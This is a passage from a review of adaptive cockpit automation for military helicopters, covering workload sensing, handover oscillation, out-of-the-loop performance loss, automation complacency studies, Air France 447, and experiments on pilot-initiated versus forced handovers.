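These experiments tested a remedy for boredom more than for overload, since the system responded to low engagement by giving the person more to do. That could be the wrong response for an exhausted pilot. Alpha activity can rise with fatigue, which lowers the index, so the system could give a sleepy pilot more flying to do when less may be safer.

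### Does help arrive at the right time?

A closed-loop experiment also has to show that the timing of the help matters, because people may do better just from getting more of it. Wilson and Russell (2007) addressed this in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. People supervised simulated unmanned aircraft while a neural network classified their workload as high or low from their body signals, and the software helped them when their workload was high.

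This improved performance significantly over both no help and help given at random times. The improvement was greater when the researchers set the difficulty level for triggering help separately for each person. This is some of the best evidence that timing help by a body signal is useful. But the participants sat at a desk, with no g-forces, vibration or danger to alter those signals.

NASA also funded studies around 2000 in which instrument-rated pilots flew a light-aircraft simulator. The researchers matched different forms of adaptive automation to the pilots' workload and compared this with non-adaptive conditions. They measured performance, reported workload, heart rate variability and eye movements, and found consistent benefits from matching. These studies are closer to flying than Wilson and Russell's, but a comparison with automation that never adapts cannot by itself show how much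 the timing contributed to the benefits.

### Tired pilots and busy pilots

The Army has since tested how well body signals distinguish workload from fatigue. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) studied 11 Army helicopter pilots during 34 hours without sleep, although one withdrew partway through. The pilots did laboratory tasks and flew a full-motion simulator at lower and higher workloads while sensors recorded their heart, brain and eye activity.

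The pilots' pupils narrowed as they became tired, and pupil size changed with fatigue in all five tasks in the main comparison. In simulated flight, heart rate, heart rate variability and one ratio of brain activity also changed with fatigue, but none of the signals showed an overall effect of workload.

This may be partly because the harder flights were not very hard. In the first session, pilots rated their workload at 31 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, compared with 22 for the easier flights. The researchers also averaged the signals over whole flights or events, which could hide short peaks. But in a desktop multitasking exercise, where higher workload clearly worsened performance, only heart rate variability and one measure of alpha activity changed with workload. These effects were small, and follow-up tests found no reliable difference between any two workload levels.

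Pupil size shows why one signal is not enough. Earlier studies found that pupils widen under high workload, but fatigue narrows them, so a pilot who is both exhausted and overloaded might have pupils of ordinary size. Bright light also narrows them, which is a problem when an aircraft flies in and out of sunlight.

The simulator flights also showed that software that looks only for overload can fail to help a pilot in trouble. In the last session, pilots held their airspeed less well in the easier condition, and the researchers saw some of them nodding off.

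Real aircraft add further difficulties. Kelley and colleagues watched the sensors closely and adjusted or reattached them as needed, which nobody could do during a mission. The U.S. Army's *Monitoring Army Aviators In-Flight* describes recordings made during five real training flights that included inverted flight and stalls. A pilot's heart may beat faster during such manoeuvres because of physical strain or fear, whether or not the pilot has too much to think about.

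### New people and new days

Published accuracy figures can make workload sensing look more ready for a cockpit than it is. *One size does not fit all* trained a program to classify heart and pupil recordings. With two classes, it correctly identified high and low task demand 70.5% of the time, and high and low reported workload 80.4% of the time.

The program classified windows of about 12 seconds, or roughly five a minute, so at 80% accuracy it would make about one mistake a minute. The demand test was also easier than real use would be, because it compared the three lowest of ten levels with the three highest and left out the four in between. When the program had to choose among all ten levels, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

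The study had only three participants, none of them pilots, though each provided about 7 to 11 hours of data. The researchers held back a fifth of the data for testing, but not all the data from any one person or day, so the figures do not show how well the program would work on a new person or on the same person on another day. Models trained on one person were on average 13% more accurate than the combined model. A separate study of pilots also found personal models worked better than group models, which suggests that a squadron could not simply install one model for everyone.

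Even a model trained on one person's data may become less accurate from one day to the next. In *The effects of day-to-day variability of physiological data on operator functional state classification*, Christensen, Estepp and colleagues (2012) recorded EEG from trained people doing a multitasking exercise on five days within a month. All three kinds of classifier did much better than chance, but they were significantly less accurate when trained on one day and tested on another. Changes to the method recovered much of the lost accuracy. Each pilot might therefore have to provide personal training data and perhaps repeat some calibration before a flight.

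### Forecasting the busy minutes

A model can warn earlier than any sensor because it forecasts the crew's workload. The Munich helicopter assistant, for example, placed the crew's upcoming tasks on a timeline to predict workload peaks. The US Army's Holistic Situational Awareness-Decision Making programme is intended to combine such forecasts with measurements of the crew to keep the workload sustainable for both the pilot at the controls and the crew member managing the mission. The software would adjust the cockpit's displays and controls based on the current situation, each person's workload and mental state, and the changes expected in the next phase.

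Godfroy-Cooper and colleagues described a Black Hawk simulator study for the programme in 2022. Test pilots flew medical evacuation routes of 23 to 30 minutes in poor visibility. They flew two routes by hand and supervised the Army's autonomous flight software on two others. The researchers also switched a set of obstacle warnings on or off. Power lines, towers and missile or radar warnings appeared along the way. Every 30 seconds, the pilots rated their workload from 1 to 5 with a knob on the stick.

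The team predicted these ratings by adding points for the phase of flight, the event and the terrain. Cruising flight counted 1, a tower combined with a radar warning added 2, and rough terrain could add about 3. The total could reach about 6, but the model capped it at 5. Such a forecast can account for a power line several minutes ahead, but not for an enemy that nobody has reported. It also gives every pilot the same score on the same route.

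The points were a first attempt, and comparing them with the pilots' ratings is a reasonable way to improve them. The paper's preliminary analysis supported the choice of events and the use of live ratings. Its summary lists five pilots, but according to its method section the team recruited fourteen. The study collected data for a future adaptive cockpit but did not test one, so it cannot show whether the programme's forecasts would lead to useful help.

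### Combining triggers

Since each trigger misses different things, designers can combine them. The benefit depends on how they do it. Suppose a body sensor detects 80% of overloads but also gives a false alarm in 20% of ordinary minutes. A performance check detects 60% and gives a false alarm in 5%. If their errors are independent, the software could use them in these ways:

| Rule for triggering help | Overloads detected | False alarms in an hour of ordinary flight |
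|---|---|---|
| Body sensor alone | 80% | 12 |
| Performance check alone | 60% | 3 |
| Either one | 92% | about 14 |
| Both together | 48% | fewer than 1 |

The software could remove clutter from the map when either heart rate or flying performance suggests that the pilot is overloaded. Requiring both signals before it takes over the sensors would miss more than half of the overloads. An event such as a radar warning could justify relaxing that requirement for a few minutes. In practice, both signals may be wrong for the same reason, since turbulence could raise a pilot's heart rate and worsen the flying at the same time.

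### When a task keeps changing hands

Even with a perfect measure of workload, the software can keep passing a task back and forth between itself and the copilot, because taking over the task lowers the workload that triggered the takeover. Suppose a sensor scan takes 30% of the copilot's available time and other work takes 50%. The software takes over the scan when workload exceeds 70% and returns it when workload is lower. At 80%, the software takes the scan, and workload falls to 50%. It then returns the scan, and workload rises to 80% again.

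The NASA researchers wanted this kind of switching because it showed that their index responded to the task. The same switching would be a nuisance in a cockpit, and Scallen and Hancock had already found in experiments that switching too often disrupts performance.

Two thresholds can prevent repeated switching, as in the queueing models of the 1970s. The software might take over the scan when the copilot's workload rises above 70% and return it only when workload falls below 40%. It then keeps the scan while the copilot's other work stays at 50%, and returns it when that work falls to 35%. Total workload then rises to 65%, which is still below the upper threshold. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the workload the task adds, in this case 30 percentage points. If the software returned the scan when workload fell below 60%, the switching would continue.

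Another remedy is a minimum holding time, which prevents a second transfer until, for example, 60 seconds after the last one. The table covers six minutes in which the copilot's other work stays at 50% and the software updates its estimate every 12 seconds.

| Rule | Transfers | Time with the copilot above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 70% | 30 | 180 seconds |
| One threshold and a 60-second hold | 6 | 180 seconds |
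| Two thresholds, 70% and 40% | 1 | 12 seconds |
| Two thresholds, with three high estimates in a row before a takeover | 1 | 36 seconds |

The holding time alone cuts the number of transfers but leaves the copilot overloaded for just as long. Waiting for three high estimates protects against a single faulty reading but adds 24 seconds of overload.

With real sensors, designers would probably need both a wide gap and a holding time, because noisy estimates can cross even widely spaced thresholds. But the hold can delay urgent help. If a threat appears five seconds after the scan has returned to the copilot, a 60-second hold keeps it there for another 55 seconds, nearly half of a two-minute attack. Designers can avoid this by applying the hold only before the machine returns a task, so that it can still take one immediately. The copilot would then go without the scan for longer than necessary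 and have more to catch up on when it came back.

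## What happens to pilots who are relieved of a task

A copilot who gets the sensor scan back after several minutes has to find out what the software has detected, what it may have missed and what needs attention now. People who resume a task this way are often slower or less accurate than people who were doing it all along. Researchers call the difference out-of-the-loop performance loss.

The classic explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but draws some examples from flight decks. The paper starts from leftover allocation, in which designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill than usual and less other work. But the machine has been doing the routine work that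 would have kept them in practice.

Bainbridge describes how manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few control movements, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may also start to overcorrect, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy handling.

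Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot has no such time to prepare when an autopilot disconnects. A helicopter flying two kilometres a minute travels about 330 metres in the ten seconds a pilot might spend working out what has happened.

### Why people fall out of the loop

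At least four things can make a takeover go badly:

- Less monitoring. The automatic scan is usually right, so the copilot looks at it less often and spends the time on the radio.
- Passive processing. The copilot looks at the sensor tracks but doesn't have to decide what they mean, and so understands them less well.
- Missing feedback. A pilot flying by hand may notice that the aircraft needs more and more correction. An autopilot can make the same corrections without any visible sign until it can no longer compensate.
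- Decayed skill. The pilot knows what to do but has not done it for months, and does it slowly or roughly.

These problems develop at different speeds and need different remedies. Feedback can disappear as soon as the machine takes over, monitoring can get worse within minutes, and skills usually fade over weeks or months. Simulator practice keeps a copilot good at scanning but doesn't show what is on the hillside during a real flight. An alarm can draw attention to a failure, but the pilot still has to know how to respond. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) calls for automation that clearly shows its state, transitions and any potential problems. This would mainly address missing feedback.

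Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested the effect of passive processing. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Full automation reduced awareness more than partial automation did.

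Endsley later explained that the participants still knew the basic facts but were worse at understanding what those facts meant for their goals, so they probably hadn't just stopped looking. Loss of skill is also an unlikely cause, because the experiment was too short for skills to fade much. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the change from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. A copilot might therefore know where every symbol is on the map but still need time to work out which one threatens the helicopter.

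### Watching a machine that is usually right

In the 1990s Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer to study monitoring. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four engine gauges for abnormal readings.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, automated the gauge task for 24 adults, who did the other two tasks by hand. When the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press the right key.

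Each ten-minute period contained 16 faults. For some participants, the software always caught 14 of them, or 87.5%. For others, it always caught nine, or about 56%. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. The software caught no faults in the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment.

Participants whose software alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability caught only about a third on average, although people doing the gauge task by hand caught more than 75%. Surprisingly, whether the constant rate was high or low made no significant difference. When the software stopped working completely, the participants with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others.

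The next table applies these averages to a ten-minute period with 16 faults. It uses 75% for manual monitoring, 32% for a person backing up software of constant reliability, and 80% for a person backing up software whose reliability alternates.

| Who watches the gauges | Caught by software | Caught by the person | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Person and software at a constant 56% | 9 | about 2 | about 11 |
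| Person and software at a constant 87.5% | 14 | fewer than 1 | nearly 15 |
| Person and alternating software, on average | 11.5 | about 3.5 | about 15 |

By this calculation, a person and the less reliable software together did slightly worse than a person working alone. The software caught more than half of the faults, but the person had mostly stopped catching the ones it missed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the research more fully in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 participants in two experiments. The difference between constant and alternating reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. The problem therefore seems to depend on competition for attention, which is high for a copilot who is also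 handling the radio and the weapons.

"Complacency" may be too harsh a word. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, so checking the gauges less often was partly a reasonable response. It was harder to justify for participants with the less reliable software, who needed to catch seven faults every ten minutes and missed most of them.

Experienced pilots had the same problem to a lesser degree. In one comparison from Morrison's collection of Navy research, eight pilots caught about 70% of the faults when working by hand and about 55% of those that the automation missed. Training or experience may have helped, but eight people are too few to establish how much.

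Some tasks are also harder to supervise. In another experiment with the same simulation, participants noticed 50% of the deviations in automated target tracking, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in fuel management. Parasuraman and colleagues describe fuel management as more complex. Whether a pump should be on depends on the fuel levels and the other pumps, so someone who checks only occasionally can't easily tell whether its setting is right. The sensor scan may have the same problem, because the meaning of a new track can depend on where earlier ones went.

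All of this software failed far more often than anybody would accept in an aircraft. The results are still relevant because rarer failures can be even harder to catch. In a 2007 study, Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as an automated system became more reliable, although other experiments on how people adjust their monitoring have produced mixed results.

Alternating reliability worked, but that is not a reason for designers to make good software fail. Bainbridge had already rejected adding artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the machine. Parasuraman's group looked for another way to renew people's attention.

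### Ten minutes of manual control

Their idea was to give the automated task back for a short time, even though nothing had gone wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested it with the same three tasks. The early account in Morrison's collection describes 18 participants, none of them pilots, who worked through three 30-minute sessions in one of three groups:

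- In the control group, the software watched the gauges for the whole 90 minutes, with the participant as a backup.
- In the "model-based" group, every participant took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The model was simply the expectation that monitoring would be poor by then.
- In the "performance-based" group, participants took over the gauges for the same ten minutes only if they had been catching too few failures. A related paper in the collection gives the threshold as 57%.

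During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught only about 35% of the failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the software took over again, with a warning beforehand. In the next ten minutes, the two groups with a manual period caught about 60% of the failures, compared with about 30% in the control group. The advantage shrank over the remaining half hour.

Experienced pilots also improved after taking the task back for ten minutes, compared with pilots who did not take it back. Pilots caught more failures than non-pilots throughout. In another experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their monitoring improved after each turn. The researchers suggested that designers could choose how often to return a task based on how well the crew needs to monitor it.

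The two ways of choosing when to return the task worked about equally well, but the experiment was a weak test of the difference. Participants caught about 35% of failures on average, so most people in the performance-based group probably fell below the 57% threshold and got the task back for the same ten minutes as everyone in the model-based group. Basing the return on performance might matter more among pilots, because some of them would stay above the threshold.

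The experiment also doesn't show why the return worked. Participants may have rebuilt their understanding of the gauges by controlling the task themselves. They also saw many more faults in those ten minutes, which may have reminded them to look. Or the change of routine may have made them more alert. A control group with a different interruption, such as ten minutes of a new task, would help separate these explanations.

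Taking back a task may also hurt performance on the others. Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout, so taking back the gauges raised their manual tasks from two to three. In the earlier experiment, which used shorter cycles, automating the gauges improved performance on the other two tasks by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A crew might lose a similar benefit during each return to manual control.

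That earlier experiment was somewhat reassuring about the handover itself. Participants worked by hand for ten minutes, with one task automated for the next ten, and by hand again for another ten, and they repeated this sequence four times. They did no worse after the automated period than before it. Ten minutes without practice was evidently too short to measurably harm simple skills they had just learned.

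In the helicopter, the best time to return the scan to the copilot is a quiet period such as transit, when the copilot can easily manage it, because there may be no time for it during an attack. But if the last period of manual scanning ended half an hour before contact, much of its benefit may have faded.

A scheduled return gives work to a crew that may not need or want it, so crews may regard it as a nuisance. Adaptive automation that relieves an overloaded crew does the opposite. Whether the machine or the crew should start the handover is a separate issue. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied how handoffs affect workload, situation awareness and trust.

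### Automating part of a task

Another way to keep people involved is to automate only part of the task. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with 30 people and a computer control task. They divided the task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, then varied which functions the person and the computer performed. At several points the automation failed and the person had to continue by hand.

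People benefited most in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but automating this function also harmed their recovery after a failure more than automating any other function did. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and improved situation awareness but did little for overall performance. Results were worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

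These results suggest that more automation does not always reduce awareness. Relieving a copilot of choosing a combat position may free attention for the battlefield, but a pilot who no longer moves the controls may have more difficulty when the autopilot fails. However, the experiment tested functions of a simple computer task, so designers cannot tell from the results which function to automate in a helicopter.

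Kaber and Endsley (2004) then combined levels of automation with adaptive cycles, alternating control of the main task between manual operation and one of several levels of automation. Participants also had to monitor a gauge. The level of automation was the main influence on performance and situation awareness in the main task, while the share of time spent under automation was the main influence on reported workload and gauge monitoring.

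Low levels of automation gave the best performance in the main task. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. Longer automated periods left more attention for the gauge. The benefits did not simply add up, so a designer who chose the best level and the best cycle separately could not expect to get the best combination.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists Kaber and Endsley's experiment among studies showing that adaptive automation can improve performance and situation awareness, reduce workload and maintain skills. Together the studies cover those benefits, but this experiment does not support all of them. Its adaptive cycles mainly improved workload and performance on the secondary task. The cycles followed a schedule, so the experiment did not test software that responds to a person's condition.

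### Does more automation make failures worse?

In the 2014 analysis of 18 experiments discussed earlier, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues found that more automation helped in routine work but hurt performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

Onnasch and colleagues also found that the harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. If the same is true in a cockpit, software that only labels the vehicles on a hillside is less likely to cause trouble when it fails than software that also picks the helicopter's next position. With the labelling software, the copilot still has to decide what to do about the vehicles, and so stays in practice.

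Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such general models help designers. They write that human factors models had been of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control. Their experiment with licensed nuclear operators, discussed earlier, found no trade-off, but in that experiment a plant valve failed, not the automation under study.

The same difference matters in aircraft. If an engine fails while the autopilot is flying, the pilot may have more attention for the engine than a pilot flying by hand. If the autopilot fails, the pilot has to take over flying and work out what went wrong. More automation could therefore help in the first kind of emergency and make the second worse. The nuclear experiment is evidence about the first kind, and the monitoring experiments about the second.

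Unlike the nuclear study, the laboratory experiments tested failures of automation, but mostly with people who had practised for minutes rather than years. The pilots in Parasuraman's simulation also monitored worse under automation, which partly addresses this weakness. But the simulation lacked the alarms, procedures and second crew member that help a real crew catch a failure.

### Air France Flight 447

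On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalls, which occur when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

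According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a suitable pitch and engine power. But the pilot who took over made large corrections to stop the aircraft from rolling and also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

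The autopilot's disconnection was obvious, so poor monitoring does not explain the accident. Lack of skill is a more likely factor. The BEA found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The problem was more that the crew had never properly learned the skill than that it had decayed. Bainbridge's point still applies, because the automation normally flew the aircraft at that altitude and the crew had to take over only when something had gone wrong.

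Poor feedback made recovery harder. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the system classified its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements could become valid again and the warning could return. The alarm therefore sometimes sounded as the crew began to correct the problem and stopped when they made it worse.

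The accident shows that a machine can hand over control just when the remaining information is hardest to interpret. The pilots had to fly by hand, diagnose the fault and coordinate with each other all at once. A more gradual handover, for example one that first held pitch and power steady while the crew read the warning, would have given them more time. The accident does not establish how much each factor contributed, or that pilots would have done better with less automation on the rest of the flight.

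Such a handover is possible only if the machine still has enough reliable information to fly. Bainbridge argues that failures requiring a response within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that designers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable. Parasuraman and colleagues describe experimental aircraft so unstable that only a computer can correct them fast enough. The designers of these aircraft provide backup computers instead of relying on the pilot. The pilot can still take back navigation or sensors, but not the task of keeping the aircraft stable.

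### Keeping skills and measuring recovery

For slower failures, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach the system's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators must also practise general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

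A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that pilots most need that practice in the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised, but they had more frequent and more serious problems with these thinking tasks.

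This qualifies Bainbridge's account of manual skill. Well-learned control movements may last longer than the ability to keep a picture of the flight in mind. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that passive processing and skill loss may make each other worse. An army that gives its crews only a few minutes of hand-flying on each mission might preserve the skill that is less likely to fade. A copilot could benefit more from spending ten minutes planning the route or interpreting sensor tracks without help.

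Military crews also differ in how much idle time they have. Parasuraman and colleagues expected boredom to be less of a problem in military aircraft than in highly automated airliners, except in long-range transports such as the C-5 and C-141. A scout helicopter crew may instead have too little spare time to practise a task that the machine usually does.

Practice does not help until the crew realises that something is wrong. Total recovery time includes noticing the failure, understanding the situation and regaining control. If a copilot takes 40 seconds to notice that the automatic scan is missing vehicles, 15 to understand the map and 5 to steer the sensor, faster steering can save at most 5 of the 60 seconds, while a clear warning could save most of the 40.

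Gradual failures are especially hard to notice because the machine keeps working. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* proposes measuring this difficulty as the loss of reliability at which a person has a 50% chance of reporting a failure within a given time. It uses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026, in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability fell by different amounts.

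Cockpit designers could use the same measure for the sensor scan. Suppose the software normally finds 95% of vehicles, and this rate must fall to 70% before half of copilots report a problem within ten minutes. The threshold is then a loss of 25 percentage points, and smaller losses would usually go unreported for at least ten minutes. The designers could compare the threshold with and without a periodic return to manual scanning to see whether the return helps trained crews notice failing software sooner.

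## Who should order the handover: experimental comparisons

When software detects that the copilot is falling behind, it can take over the sensor scan itself or light up a switch and wait for the copilot to press it. Advocates of machine initiative expect the copilot to be too busy for the switch, while advocates of crew control expect the copilot to understand the situation better after pressing it. To test these claims, an experiment must keep the automation and the moment of need the same and change only who makes the final decision.

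### Twenty-four Army aviators

Vogl and colleagues came close to this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, in a study dated November 2025 and issued as report 2026-02. They recruited 24 rated Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Each pilot sat at a desktop computer and did four tasks at once:

- When one of four lights came on, press the matching joystick button within five seconds.
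- Listen for a call sign on the radio and change the radio settings as instructed.
- Keep a drifting circle over a target with the joystick.
- Keep two fuel tanks near a set level by switching pumps on and off.

A workload model determined when the pilots needed help. The researchers had calculated workload scores for 192 combinations of tasks. Because they had scripted the events, the program could look up the workload for the past ten seconds and the next five. When workload rose above an upper threshold, the program chose the task whose automation would reduce it most. When workload fell below a lower threshold, it chose a task to return to the pilot.

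The researchers varied whether handover was voluntary or forced and whether the pilot had an extra panel. With voluntary handover, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot could ignore the suggestion. With forced handover, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it. The extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave the pilot some influence over how the software chose. Without it, pilots saw only the switches. Each pilot spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations, in varying order.

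The researchers also deliberately made the automation mediocre, with target scores of 85% on tracking and 80% on the other tasks, about as good as a novice or slightly better. Handing over a task was therefore not always a good idea, so pilots had a reason to consider each suggestion.

### What changed when pilots could choose

The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test situation awareness and tracked the pilots' eyes to see how closely they watched automated tasks. The next table shows the published results averaged over the two displays.

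| Measure | Forced handover | Voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Communications score | 44 | 69 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while it was automated | 26% | 13% |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire | 62 | 61 |

All the differences except the one in workload were statistically significant.

Vogl and colleagues also give effect sizes for combined measures of situation awareness, trust and workload. For these tests,

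effect size = F ÷ (F + 23),

where F compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over, and 23 is the number of pilots minus one. For the effect of handover on situation awareness, F was 31.75, so the effect size was 31.75 ÷ 54.75 = 0.58. This means that the type of handover accounted for 58% of the variation in that comparison, and differences in how individual pilots responded to it accounted for the rest. It does not mean that pilots understood 58% more. The effect size was 0.34 for trust and only 0.07 for workload, which could easily be due to chance.

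The gain in comprehension is large, but the questions may have favoured voluntary handover. One example asked which tasks the software had automated in the previous round, which pilots would remember more easily if they had operated the switches themselves. This knowledge is still useful because a crew that has lost track of who is writing the spot report may leave it unwritten. But it is narrower than an understanding of the battlefield, and pilots did worse on the perception questions when handover was voluntary.

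The result for trust is also open to interpretation. Pilots who handed over tasks voluntarily watched the automated tasks less, and Vogl and colleagues conclude that their trust was better calibrated. However, trust is well calibrated when it matches the software's reliability, which the researchers kept constant. Pilots who pay less attention to software that performs like a novice may be complacent. Pilots in the forced condition may also have looked at tasks more often just to see which ones were automated. The trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference.

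### Did the explanations add to the workload?

The researchers report that the explanatory panel increased workload, with an effect size of 0.35. They had expected it to reduce workload, since pilots would not have to guess what the software was doing. An earlier literature review from the same laboratory, by Vogl and colleagues, had recommended clear explanations, especially during handovers. After the experiment, the researchers recommended hiding the explanations during demanding phases of flight and letting pilots call them up when needed. They ranked voluntary handover without the panel first and forced handover with the panel last.

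The averages in the same report do not fit this conclusion well. The strongest evidence for it is a measure of how efficiently pilots combined their tasks, with an effect size of 0.92. The researchers reversed its sign so that larger numbers would mean more workload. With the original sign, where higher numbers mean better multitasking, pilots averaged 0.63 without the panel and about 0.80 with it.

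The results for projection, the ability to anticipate events, have the same problem. The text says that pilots did better without the panel, but the averages are 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. Either some of the published averages are wrong or the conclusion is. Pilots also rated their workload at about 61 both with and without the panel. These results are too uncertain to justify removing explanations from a cockpit. The comprehension result for voluntary handover is more reliable because the text and the averages agree.

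### From a desktop to a cockpit

A desktop test isolates the handover well. The program already had every scripted event, so faulty sensors could not affect the comparison. In an aircraft, some triggers would be wrong. A pilot can decline a mistaken offer but not a mistaken forced takeover, so voluntary handover might have a larger advantage in flight. But a pilot flying low over a hillside may also find it harder to look at a switch than someone at a desk, which could reduce that advantage.

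Even on the desktop, the two conditions did not provide exactly the same help. Pilots could accept a suggestion late or ignore it, and their choice affected the workload that triggered the next suggestion. Vogl and colleagues do not report how often pilots accepted suggestions or how quickly they responded.

The forced condition was also stricter than many real systems, because pilots could not take a task back. Even the F-16's ground-collision system lets the pilot cancel a pull-up. The study therefore compared free choice with no choice, and did not test a takeover that the pilot could veto. Its ten-minute sessions were too short to show how trust develops over months of flying.

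### When choosing is an extra task

An older comparison favours letting the machine order the handover. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 in each. The students tracked a target, managed fuel, watched automated gauges for failures and tried to remember the readings on other displays. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

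In the first experiment, the students' brain waves controlled the switching. Every two seconds, the software calculated an engagement index from the previous 20 seconds of EEG data. In the second, students who wanted help pressed the space bar, which automated the tracking for ten seconds. The researchers chose ten seconds because that was the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment.

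Half of the students in each experiment could not influence the switching, and each of them received the same schedule of switches as a student who could. In the second experiment, both groups therefore got the same help at the same times, so the difference between them directly measures the burden of choosing. Students who had to press the button rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for those who received the help without choosing it. Their error on the fuel task was also 43% larger.

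Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose brain waves controlled the automation in the first experiment with those who controlled it by button in the second. Workload averaged 59 with the brain-controlled system and 73 with the button, while performance did not differ reliably. The brain signal itself probably explains little of this gap. In the first experiment, students whose own brain waves controlled the switching did not perform reliably better, or report reliably less workload, than students who received someone else's schedule. The signal did help students inclined to be complacent about automation, who remembered the displays better when the system followed their own brain waves. Otherwise, the main benefit seems to have been that students did not have to decide when to switch.

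Choosing automation was also unusually laborious, because a student who wanted a minute of automatic tracking had to press the button six times. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time. Those who used it more often tracked less accurately, though they may have pressed the button because they were already struggling. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer automatic period, or one whose length the user could set, might have worked better.

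The Army pilots had an easier job because a switch turned red, so they did not have to notice that they needed help or work out which task to hand over. This may be why voluntary handover did not raise their workload ratings. The two studies suggest that answering an offer of help takes much less effort than deciding to ask for it, but they cannot prove this because they used different people and tasks.

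### Noise, clocks and frustrated controllers

Two Swiss-funded experiments with a simulated process-control plant found little difference in performance. In one, 36 people trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in loud noise. The automation changed in response to events for one group and in response to participants' performance for another, while a third group changed it themselves. People who controlled the automation managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues' work would suggest.

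In the other Swiss-funded experiment, with 60 people, the operator always chose the level of automation. Some could choose freely, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because operators chose more automation when it was noisy. Evidently, people under moderate stress can still ask for help. Requiring a choice worked slightly better, which fits the idea that prompts help because the operator doesn't have to remember to ask.

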